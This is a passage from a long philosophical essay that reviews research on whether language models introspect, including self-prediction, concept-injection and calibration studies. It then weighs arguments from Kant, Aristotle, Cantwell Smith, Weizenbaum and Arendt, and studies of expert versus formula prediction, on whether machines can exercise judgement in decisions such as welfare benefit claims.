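### Predicting one's own behaviour

Many researchers who look for self-models in networks look for *introspection*, which means reporting an internal state based on that state rather than on outside evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A person can tell that she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, while others must rely on what she does or says. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*.

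Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for a self-model by having models predict their own answers. They might ask a model what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning.

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On datasets left out of the training, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and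 Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself more accurately than it predicted the other, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without training it on any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. So its predictions can't have come only from what it had learned about its old behaviour.

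However, GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself (76.5% against 74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" The models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally computes the answer it would give and then computes the property from that, which would explain why one word is easier than a whole story. This would count as privileged access, but, as Singh and colleagues point out, the model could work out "Fuji" and find its second letter without representing itself as answering.

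Singh and colleagues regard a study by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result of this kind. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose things such as a condo or a refrigerator for 100 imaginary people. The team randomly set how much five attributes mattered to each person, but the training examples contained only the choices. When asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights that actually drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. Answers from models without this training were almost unrelated to those weights.

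The models could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because the questions came in a separate conversation. But training may have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences themselves. Similarly, a person can know that she is impatient even while she feels calm.

### Why the tests of privileged access disagree

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no privileged access in 21 open models that had no special training in self-prediction. Their method relies on the fact that a language model gives every sentence a probability. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they computed

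direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

A model's direct preference between two sentences is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model makes the correct sentence ten times as probable as the incorrect one, its direct preference is log 10, or about 2.3. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. A model that introspects should give answers that match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's.

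Some advantage would appear even without introspection, because every model is more similar to itself than to any other. Song and colleagues therefore included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. After accounting for similarity, they found no extra connection between a model's answers and its own probabilities. They got the same result when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text.

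Comparing twins is a severe test, perhaps too severe. If two models have nearly identical preferences, even perfect introspection would barely help a model match its own preferences better than its twin's. It is more telling that the models' answers matched their own probabilities poorly, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25 on the grammar questions that divided the models.

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's team may have got a different result because its models were trained to predict themselves and its comparison did not control for how similar the models were. The training alone may explain the difference, since Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before it. Training might connect a model's reports to its internal states in a way that ordinary language models mostly lack, at least for these tasks.

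Part of the disagreement is over what "introspection" means. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose a lightweight definition: a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. One example is a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the computer picks each token. A high temperature might make a model write a wild story, from which the model could correctly infer that its temperature is high. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues object that anyone else could infer the same from the story. They found that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. On their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any process available to an outsider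 that uses the same amount of computation or less.

Their definition is better for testing privileged access, but the self-model argument does not obviously need such access. A woman who rereads her diary and realises that she misjudged a friend is using evidence that anyone could read, but she still represents the earlier belief as hers and as mistaken. Carruthers thinks that people generally learn about their own minds by interpretation, in much the way they learn about other people's. If he is right, a network that learned about itself by interpretation would be no worse off than a person.

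### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to separate introspection from such inferences by changing a model's activations directly and asking the model whether it detected the change. His method, *concept injection*, is a form of the steering that made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

To find a pattern for "dust", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded a layer's activations just before the answer, and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a layer with only two units, the activations might be (3, 1) for dust and average (1, 1) for the other words, which leaves the pattern (2, 0). He then multiplied the pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the activations while the model was processing something else. At strength 2, activations of (1, 2) would become (5, 2).

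Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to identify the concept, and it had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have picked up the concept from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and at the best strength. This figure is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the best of many settings tried. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. That is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still well below 20%.

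Most trials failed. In one, injecting "ocean" clearly affected the model's output, but the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When injections were too strong, the model rambled about the concept or produced garbled text.

Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. Injection did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which counts against the idea that it made the model more likely to answer yes to anything. To test whether the model claimed detections only as a way to bring up dust, he told it to name a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention dust without claiming a detection. It still succeeded on 18% of trials. When the prompt left out the explanation of injected thoughts and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

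Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if

- the description is accurate,
- it would have changed if the state had been different,
- the state influences it internally, and not by way of text that the model has already written,
- it comes from an internal representation *of* the state, and is not just the state put directly into words.

The last criterion matters most to the self-model argument. If a model is stimulated so that it is inclined to say "love" and is then asked what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without representing anything about its thoughts. Answering whether a thought was injected at all seems to require a further step, since the pattern for a word like "dust" does not by itself produce a yes. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own thoughts, and accepts that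 he has not shown this directly.

In another experiment, he tested whether a model treats an output as its own. He inserted "bread" as the model's answer to an unrelated question, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. If he injected the pattern for bread into the activations before the word appeared, the model more often claimed to have meant the word and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the pattern after the word did not have this effect.

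This comes closer to representing something as one's own than detecting dust does. Still, Lindsey suggests that a consistency check could explain the result, with the model only comparing the word with its earlier prediction of what would come next. The most sensitive layer was also different from the layer that worked best for detecting injections, so a single general self-model probably does not explain both results.

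### Something unusual or something altered

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues published a "reality check" on this research, which set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning that the model could not give its report from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation about another of the model's representations.

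They add the second-order condition because every answer a network gives depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review's tone but doesn't report on that representation. An engineer could also write a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might detect injections reliably without representing the activations as its own or as anything else.

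Some earlier experiments did not even meet the condition of privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model examples from each group, and had it sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could sort them at least as well as the model using only the input, before any layer had processed it. When they grouped the sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

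They got a similar result for a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a fact or a competing falsehood, such as Paris or Rome as the capital of France. A classifier that received only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. On one measure it was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B.

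Concept injection does provide privileged access, since the text gives no sign of the injection. But in Lindsey's design, the model's state was unusual in every trial where someone had altered its activations, so a model that detected only the unusual state would score the same as one that detected the alteration itself. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but opened the prompt with an insistent claim that the model was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi.

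They could not inject patterns into Anthropic's models, so they used open ones. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the ordinary trials and 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, much as in Lindsey's study. But it also reported one on 48.5% of the gaslight trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had higher detection rates than Gemma, but they also reported injections on gaslight trials.

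The researchers then added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, Llama identified the injection and the prompt as the cause about equally often. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports track whether something is unusual, not whether someone has altered the activations. They argue that success in Lindsey's design therefore cannot establish that the models introspect, but they do not conclude that the models lack introspection.

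That conclusion seems right, although a model that detected only oddity would have produced cleaner results. Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for manipulated prompts, though its answers to injections varied a lot between concepts. It also missed most of the manipulated prompts, which it could have recognised just by reading them, so some of its failures may have come from not following the task.

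In the main experiments, Llama's best results came from an injection at layer 2 of 80, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with one about two thirds of the way through its layers. Changing such an early layer may have much the same effect as changing the words, which would make the two harder to tell apart. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the three-option test on Opus 4.1 itself.

Other work supports the idea that models detect something general. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found, according to Singh and colleagues, that models can notice an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and that they often guess a common word. The ability may still be useful outside such experiments. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models trained to report low-level internal signals. The parts of the network that detected artificial changes also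 helped report naturally arising signals, though the overlap was only moderate.

A model could pass the three-option test without satisfying the second-order condition, because it might recognise each kind of trial by its own telltale sign. Singh and colleagues describe better evidence. A feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the rest of the network should use it as information about the processing, for instance to make an answer more cautious. Researchers should also be able to separate the feature from its usual trigger. If large activations set it off, they should test it on large activations without an injection and on injections that leave the activations small.

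### Proprioception in language models

Some questions about a network's internal states are easier to check than others. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) borrows the term "proprioception" from the bodily sense that lets people know where their arms are with their eyes shut. This sense relies on receptors in the muscles that respond to stretching. Other people can see whether someone's arm is where she thinks it is, but they can't check her report of a private thought in this way.

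His main example comes from *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. One question is which expert the router ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. The text does not contain the answer, and ordinary training never gives a model feedback about its own routing.

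Geiping calls a trained ability to report such a state proprioception if an observer with full access to the network could check the report, if the state is not directly visible in the text, and if natural changes in the state would change the report even when the text stayed the same. He found that models could learn to report their routing and several other states without losing their other abilities. One of these states was the *entropy* of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

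These results count against any claim that networks cannot report their own states. But reporting an expert's number is rather like a phone displaying its battery level. The router's choice is not a view about cats, so it can't be wrong about them. Entropy is more relevant because it reflects the model's uncertainty about the next word, but that uncertainty can be very low even when the sentence is false.

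### Knowing that one might be wrong

Error rates provide evidence closer to what the argument requires. Suppose two models each answer seven of ten questions correctly. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly *calibrated*, because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence doesn't show which three answers are wrong. Model B assigns 90% to the seven correct answers and 80% to the three wrong ones. Its average confidence of 87% is too high, but its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call this separation *metacognitive sensitivity*.

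Model A's 70% could be a remembered fact about itself, which anyone who had marked its earlier tests could also supply. Model B has something more like the ability to think "I might be wrong about this one". *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites conflicting research on how well language models do this. Some studies find behaviour resembling human self-monitoring, while others conclude that models are far from judging confidence effectively. The paper also cites evidence that models from several families state falsehoods with high certainty.

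Even good sensitivity might not involve representing one's own beliefs. Lindsey describes a model in which the mechanism that registered whether a person or thing was familiar seemed to work separately from those that retrieved information about it. The model could apparently classify a name as familiar or unfamiliar without retrieving that information. People may do something similar. Psychologists have found that people can judge how well they will remember something by how familiar it seems.

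Predicting one's own behaviour is less relevant than recognising that one of one's views is mistaken. A woman may know, without any thought of error, that she will order the soup. She may also be bad at predicting her own choices but quick to notice when she has misread a menu. The experiments by Binder and colleagues are good evidence that a model can have information about itself that an outsider lacks, but they were not designed to show that a model can recognise one of its views as mistaken.

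Some philosophers would require more than the ability to recognise a mistake. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Robert Brandom's view that making a claim commits the speaker to defend it if challenged, withdraw it if the defence fails, and bear the consequences. Fenoglio accepts that models may represent their own states and report them reliably, but denies that this could ever amount to making a commitment. In his view, commitment depends on having a position among people who hold one another to account, so no test of a model's abilities could establish it.

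The self-model argument doesn't need this much. A castaway who marks a tree each day may realise that she missed a mark while she was ill, and correct her count with nobody there to hold her to it. Fenoglio could reply that the castaway learned to count among people who corrected her. But that concerns where her ability came from, and language models also learn from text in which people correct one another.

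The argument does require that a system can represent its present view as possibly wrong and use that representation to revise it. The system can form this representation in any way, so a model that rereads its own haiku, finds an extra syllable and changes the line may have one, even if it fails every test of privileged access. The unqualified claim that networks lack such a representation is therefore doubtful. But a model could also make that correction by checking the poem as it would check anyone else's, and the experiments so far do not establish whether it represents the mistake as its own. Cantwell Smith would also require commitment, though as a condition of judgement.

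## The case that judgement is more than calculation

Kant argues in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), that no set of rules, however long, can decide cases by itself. He separates what he calls understanding, the ability to supply rules, from judgement, the ability to work out whether a given thing falls under them. If he is right, a computer that only follows rules could never fully replace an official.

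Suppose a benefits office pays an allowance to anyone who provides "substantial care" for a disabled relative. A man applies because he spends every evening with his father. The office could give its official a second rule, that 20 hours a week is substantial, but she would then have to decide whether the hours when the father is asleep count. A third rule might count those hours if the son is "available", but she would still have to decide whether he is available while mowing the lawn.

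Someone who could apply each rule only by consulting another would never reach a decision. At some point she has to apply a rule without a further rule to guide her. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A doctor or a judge may know excellent rules well enough to teach them to others and still misapply them.

Exact wording doesn't remove the need for judgement. A program can compare 22 hours with 20 without any judgement, but someone must first decide which hours to enter.

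### A carer whom the rule did not foresee

Aristotle addresses a different problem, in which a rule clearly applies but gives the wrong result. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he explains that laws have to be general, but some matters are too varied for any general statement to be right every time. The lawgiver therefore lays down what is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes fail. Equity means correcting the law in those cases by deciding as the lawgiver would have if he had been present. He compares equity to a lead ruler, which builders could bend to fit each stone.

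Suppose the carer's allowance stops when a carer spends more than 28 days in a row away from the relative's home. The rule's purpose is to stop paying people who are no longer providing care. Nadia looks after her son, who has severe epilepsy and cannot speak. He goes into hospital for six weeks, and she sleeps in a chair by his bed because only she can tell from his movements that a seizure is coming. She has been away from home for 42 days, so the allowance stops.

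To decide fairly, an official has to notice that the son was not at home either, so in this case being away from home did not mean being away from him. She also has to notice that the nurses took over some of Nadia's work but not the part only Nadia could do. One reason to refuse is that the state was already paying for the nurses. The official should also consider who else would benefit from an exception, such as a father who visits his daughter in hospital for an hour on Sundays. Whether the law lets her act on any of this is a separate question.

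The office could amend the rule so that absences don't count while the relative is in hospital. That would help Nadia, but the office would also have to pay a man who takes a six-week holiday while his mother is in hospital. A second amendment could require the carer to keep providing care in the hospital, but someone would then have to decide whether reading aloud to a mother in a coma counts as care. Each amendment may get more cases right, but Aristotle held that amendments will never cover every case.

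However, working out what a lawgiver would have wanted is partly prediction, which networks do well. A current language model given Nadia's letter would probably notice that she had been with her son the whole time. Neither a system nor an official could tell this from the entry "days away from home: 42" alone. The example shows that a fair decision takes more than the stated rule and the recorded number, but it does not show that only a person can supply the rest.

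### Networks that learn from examples

Kant's argument is most damaging to older AI programs, which followed rules that programmers wrote. A neural network would instead learn from past claims, without anyone giving it a rule for "substantial care".

Even if the network's arithmetic counts as a rule, the computer's circuits simply carry it out, without first having to work out whether the case falls under it. The regress therefore ends in a physical process, as it presumably does in the official, whose brain does a great deal that she knows nothing about. The argument shows that applying a rule can't always involve consulting another rule, but this leaves open whether the ability to apply rules could be mechanical.

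A defender of Kant could reply that a physical process only produces an answer, and nothing in the process makes the answer correct. A faulty calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does. This is true, but it applies equally to brains. For both brains and machines, the standard of correctness has to come from outside the process, such as from the purpose of the law or the people who check the decision.

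Kant himself thought that examples improve judgement, and called them its "go-cart", the wheeled frame in which toddlers learned to walk. That sounds rather like training a network. But he also warned that examples seldom fit a rule exactly, and that people who rely on them get used to applying a rule as a formula without understanding it in general. Something similar happened when Claude solved a ConceptARC puzzle by choosing the second-smallest colour number. Likewise, if a network trained on 10,000 past claims in which a long absence nearly always meant that care had stopped, it would learn to turn Nadia down, even though the examples were good.

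Kant believed that even an ordinary concept such as *dog* requires a hidden skill. He described the concept as a rule by which the imagination can outline a four-footed animal in general, without settling on any particular dog, and he doubted that anyone would ever discover how the mind does this. Image networks now recognise dogs without a stated rule, so machines seem able to do at least part of what this skill does.

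Recognising dogs may seem very different from weighing Nadia's claim, and a distinction Kant later drew helps to explain why. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790), he contrasts *determining* judgement, which starts from a rule and asks whether a case falls under it, with *reflecting* judgement, which starts from a case and looks for a rule that is not yet available. An official who works out which feature of a hospital stay matters is using reflecting judgement. The best models now do something similar on the ARC puzzles, but the designer of each puzzle had a rule in mind, whereas nobody has yet decided what a hospital stay should mean for carers.

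Seo (2025), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective*, also draws on Kant to object that a network's outputs lack the form of a judgement. If a network outputs 1 when a picture contains a human face and 0 when it doesn't, a 0 could mean that the picture has no human face, or that it has a non-human one. In a benefits office, a 0 could similarly mean that Nadia is not entitled to the allowance or that her file does not establish that she is, and only the second gives her a reason to send more evidence. This ambiguity is a good reason not to accept bare numbers as decisions. The objection has less force against a language model, which can write out which of the two is meant. Seo replies that people still cannot easily tell whether the model understands its own sentences, but that is the separate question of whether networks have concepts.

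### Reckoning and judgement

If a machine could in principle judge, anyone who denies that current machines do so has to identify what they lack. Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, tried to do this in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the theme of his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished two kinds of intelligence. *Reckoning* is the calculation that computers excel at, and he included what neural networks do in this. *Judgement* is dispassionate deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation.

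Smith's case starts from how people divide the world into things. The first AI programs worked with symbols for separate, well-defined objects, but Smith thought the world does not come already divided into such objects. Lucy Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, explains his comparison with a group of islands. The number of islands depends on how small an outcrop one counts. The rock is there regardless, but people divide it into islands to suit purposes such as navigation. Smith calls this *registering* the world. He gave neural networks credit for working with the mass of detail beneath such categories, which the earlier programs had ignored.

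He still thought that they only reckon. As Keer's quotations from the book make clear, a system that judges must

- take objects as objects, which exist apart from any description of them,
- know the difference between appearance and reality,
- *defer* to the world, so that when a representation and its object disagree, the object takes precedence,
- be committed, so that getting things right matters to the system itself.

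The entry "42 days absent" in Nadia's file is a representation, and an official with judgement understands that it has to match what Nadia actually did. If Nadia rings to explain about the hospital, the official corrects the file and would be uneasy leaving it unchanged. Smith argues that a reckoning system may process the entry faultlessly but does not grasp that it is about Nadia.

Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after Smith's death, that he used "dispassionate" to mean a fair and open-minded way of thinking that still involves caring about the world. She also quotes his view that a system can't take an object as an object unless it takes itself to be a knower. This is a demanding version of the claim that understanding needs a self-model.

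### The swapped USB stick

In Smith's best-known example, which Keer quotes, a user clicks a button to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick.

Smith thinks the computer's failure was more than bad luck, because the computer has no way to distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that happens to fit it. A better sensor would not necessarily help, since the two sticks need not differ at the moment of copying in any way that could physically affect the computer. Smith thinks representation exists to deal with this problem. It allows a system to be answerable to things beyond those acting on it at the moment, with the support of a large network of social practices. Ownership is presumably one of these practices, since it makes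 one stick the user's and the other the trickster's.

An engineer will object that USB sticks often have serial numbers, which the computer could check. Smith could answer that this would only give the computer a longer description, "the stick in the slot with number 4471", and that a trickster could fool it by copying the number. An exact duplicate would fool the stick's owner too. But when she later hears about the trickster, she can work out that her file is on the wrong stick and look for her own, which the copying program cannot do.

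A language model that can operate a computer could look through the logs, conclude that the file had gone to the wrong stick, and ask for the right one. The example therefore shows that a simple copying program lacks something, but it is less clear that this kind of system lacks it too. Smith would probably have called the model's response more reckoning, so it is important to know what he would have accepted as evidence of anything else.

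### Testing for commitment

Researchers could design experiments for three of Smith's four conditions. To test whether a system takes objects as objects, they could tell it about a swap after the event and check whether it corrects every later step that depended on the wrong stick. To test whether it distinguishes appearance from reality, they could give it a file that records a claimant as dead, along with a phone message she left that morning. To test deference, they could leave the crucial evidence out of the file but somewhere the system could find it, and see whether it looks without being told to.

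Commitment is harder to test. Smith defines reckoning partly as the work of systems that cannot understand what their representations are about. If every success by a computer counts as reckoning because computers aren't committed, the definition already contains the conclusion. Keer is sympathetic to Smith but found it hard to tell when he was sketching a specific mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory. In a comment on her review, David Chapman suggested that nobody clearly understands what "actually caring about the world" could mean, though he agreed that AI systems lack it. Holding both views is awkward but not absurd, since people could tell that a corpse was not alive long before they had a good theory of life.

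Commitment can be tested if it is defined by behaviour. A committed decider keeps checking even when checking takes a lot of effort and nobody is watching, and refuses to sign a decision that the evidence does not support. By this standard, a machine might do better than a bored official who checks only when she expects an audit. Smith would presumably reject this definition, because he required that the outcome matter *to the system*, and a machine might behave this way only because the outcome mattered to its designers.

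A public office, though, may mostly need the behaviour. The main risk is in situations that nobody foresaw. A designer can build in checks for the problems she has thought of, but someone who cares about a claimant may look into a problem that no designer considered. Mitchell illustrates the difficulty with a children's book that Deb Raji and colleagues discussed in a 2021 paper on AI benchmarks. The Muppet monster Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, and finds a last door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Mitchell thinks AI still can't deal reliably with this "everything else". This is a claim about performance, so new evidence could overturn it even if nobody settles what caring is.

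Mitchell also believes that Smith's argument applies to language models, although Smith wrote his book before they became widespread. The models start from text, in which people have already divided the world into things and named them, but a trainee official also gets "carer" and "absence" ready-made from the statute. The test is whether either can recognise when such a category does not fit the case. Mitchell adds, as her own view, that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

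### Decisions that computers should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected mainly that computers ought not to perform certain tasks even if engineers could make them do so. He made this argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), ten years after publishing ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it was a moral mistake even to put the question this way.

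His argument mixes two claims. One is that a computer has never been a child, been ill or depended on anyone, so its intelligence will always be alien to human concerns. Language models make this less certain, because they have learned from a vast amount of writing by people who have had these experiences. They may still miss much that people seldom write down.

Weizenbaum also claims that some tasks involve respect and understanding between people, and that giving those tasks to a machine is wrong in itself. If Nadia is entitled to have another person consider her situation, a more accurate program cannot give her that. But Weizenbaum needs to explain which decisions create this entitlement. Few people feel wronged when a program works out their pension age, and Nadia might rather be paid promptly than have someone sympathetic hear her case.

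The political theorist Hannah Arendt made a similar complaint about human officials in *Lying in Politics* (1971), her essay on the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of American policy in Vietnam. She described officials who prided themselves on being rational and liked to attach percentages to risks and returns. They "did not judge; they calculated", she wrote, and their memos sometimes gave her the impression that a computer had been let loose in Southeast Asia.

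The standard calculation of this kind multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

If a bombing campaign has a 60% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 40% chance of a loss worth 5, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. That is better than doing nothing, if doing nothing is worth 0. The arithmetic is correct, but no long record of similar wars supports the 60%. The size of the loss depends on whose deaths the planners count, and their options may not include withdrawal. People have to settle all of this before they can calculate the expected value. Arendt, drawing on Kant's account of taste, held that judging means considering a matter from other people's standpoints, and that a judgement is valid only for the people whose standpoints the judge has considered.

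One reply is that the planners calculated badly. Arendt accused them of ignoring facts, and a better estimate that included Vietnamese lives might have weighed against the war. Utilitarians, who think the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, need not accept a deep division between judging and calculating. Thomas Hobbes described reason as "nothing but reckoning" in 1651. But someone would still have had to decide that Vietnamese lives belonged in the sum. Utilitarians have a principle that requires including them, but that principle is not a result of the calculation.

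Training a network also depends on earlier decisions, such as which past cases to use and how heavily to penalise each kind of error. A benefits office that installs a network therefore moves much of the judgement to the people who set up the system, who will never read Nadia's letter.

### Officials who reckon

Smith regarded judgement as a standard people should aspire to in their thinking, and many officials fall short of it, as Arendt's planners did. An official with 60 files to get through in a day and a manual that forbids exceptions may refuse Nadia as mechanically as any program would. If officials seldom use their capacity for judgement, that capacity alone is a poor reason to leave decisions to them. It would be more useful to know how often people and machines each make mistakes, and how much harm those mistakes do.

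According to Mitchell, Smith's fears about AI were that people would rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect the same of human minds. The example of the official with 60 files suggests that the second fear has some basis, although manuals and targets are much older than neural networks.

Smith's idea of judgement resembles the practical wisdom that Aristotle described long before there were computers. A critic might still suspect that "judgement" is only a name for whatever machines cannot do yet, which is not entirely fair to Smith but has some precedent. In the eighteenth century people admired brilliant mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but it came to seem mindless once machines could calculate.

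A more practical difficulty is telling which cases need judgement. An office might automate routine claims and send unusual ones to officials, but Nadia's claim looked routine, since 42 is more than 28. Any rule for sorting claims will have gaps of its own, and Kant's regress starts again. The office can partly address this by letting claimants ask for a person and by having officials check a random sample of refusals. If 200 refusals were like Nadia's and officials checked 5% of all refusals, they would see about 10 of the 200. That might be enough to reveal the problem, but the other 190 or so claimants would still have lost their allowance unless they asked for a person.

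Some lawyers would let language models help with part of a case but leave the decision to a judge. Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, suggested in a 2024 opinion that judges might consult models about the ordinary meaning of words. The case concerned whether installing a trampoline in someone's garden was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that he opposes asking a model how the case itself should be decided. One of his reasons is that it just feels wrong, which he calls the "ick factor".

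The feeling is a weak argument, but Kant's distinction might supply a better one. The model would help with the rule, by explaining what "landscaping" generally covers, and the judge would decide whether this trampoline falls under it. In practice these tasks are hard to separate. If the trampoline is sunk into the lawn and the model answers that landscaping includes any permanent change to the ground, the judge has very little left to decide.

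Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, oppose even the more limited use, arguing that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers, whether to interpret a term in a contract or, as a few enthusiasts propose, to decide whole cases. Their objection differs in kind from Weizenbaum's because a sufficiently reliable model might overcome it. Someone who thinks that Nadia is owed a hearing by another person would still object, however much the model improved.

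## The case for replacing human decision-makers

One argument for replacing human decision-makers is that the choice between a person and a machine should depend on how their decisions compare, whether or not the machine understands anything. If a carer wrongly loses her allowance, it does not help her that the official who stopped it understood what caring involves. This argument is older than deep networks, and the best-known evidence for it comes from formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

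### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared how well experts and formulas predicted outcomes such as graduate students' performance. Both predictions use the same facts about a person, such as test scores and grades. In *clinical* prediction, an expert weighs the facts in her head. In *statistical* prediction, a formula usually multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers then check both predictions against what happened.

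In studies comparing their predictions, formulas have usually matched or beaten experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that by 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which clinicians had done better, and that another psychologist disputed it. Grove and Meehl later drew on 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6–16%. The two often performed about equally well, in which case the formula is still preferable if it costs less.

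Dawes wanted to know how crude a formula could be and still predict better than experts. He used data on 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers had rated them on a five-point scale. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only 0.19 with the teachers' later ratings. A formula using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38 when Dawes fitted its weights to part of the data and tested it on the rest. When he gave the three measures equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.48.

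Equal weighting only makes sense once the facts are on a common scale:

standard score = (score − average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 in their grades, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An applicant with 750 and 3.3 is two standard deviations above average on the test and one below in grades, and so gets 2 − 1 = 1. Another with 680 and 3.7 gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and ranks higher.

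Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan went further and chose the weights at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. They made 10,000 such formulas for each set of data. These were the average correlations with the outcome:

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
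| First-year grades, with Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades, with Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
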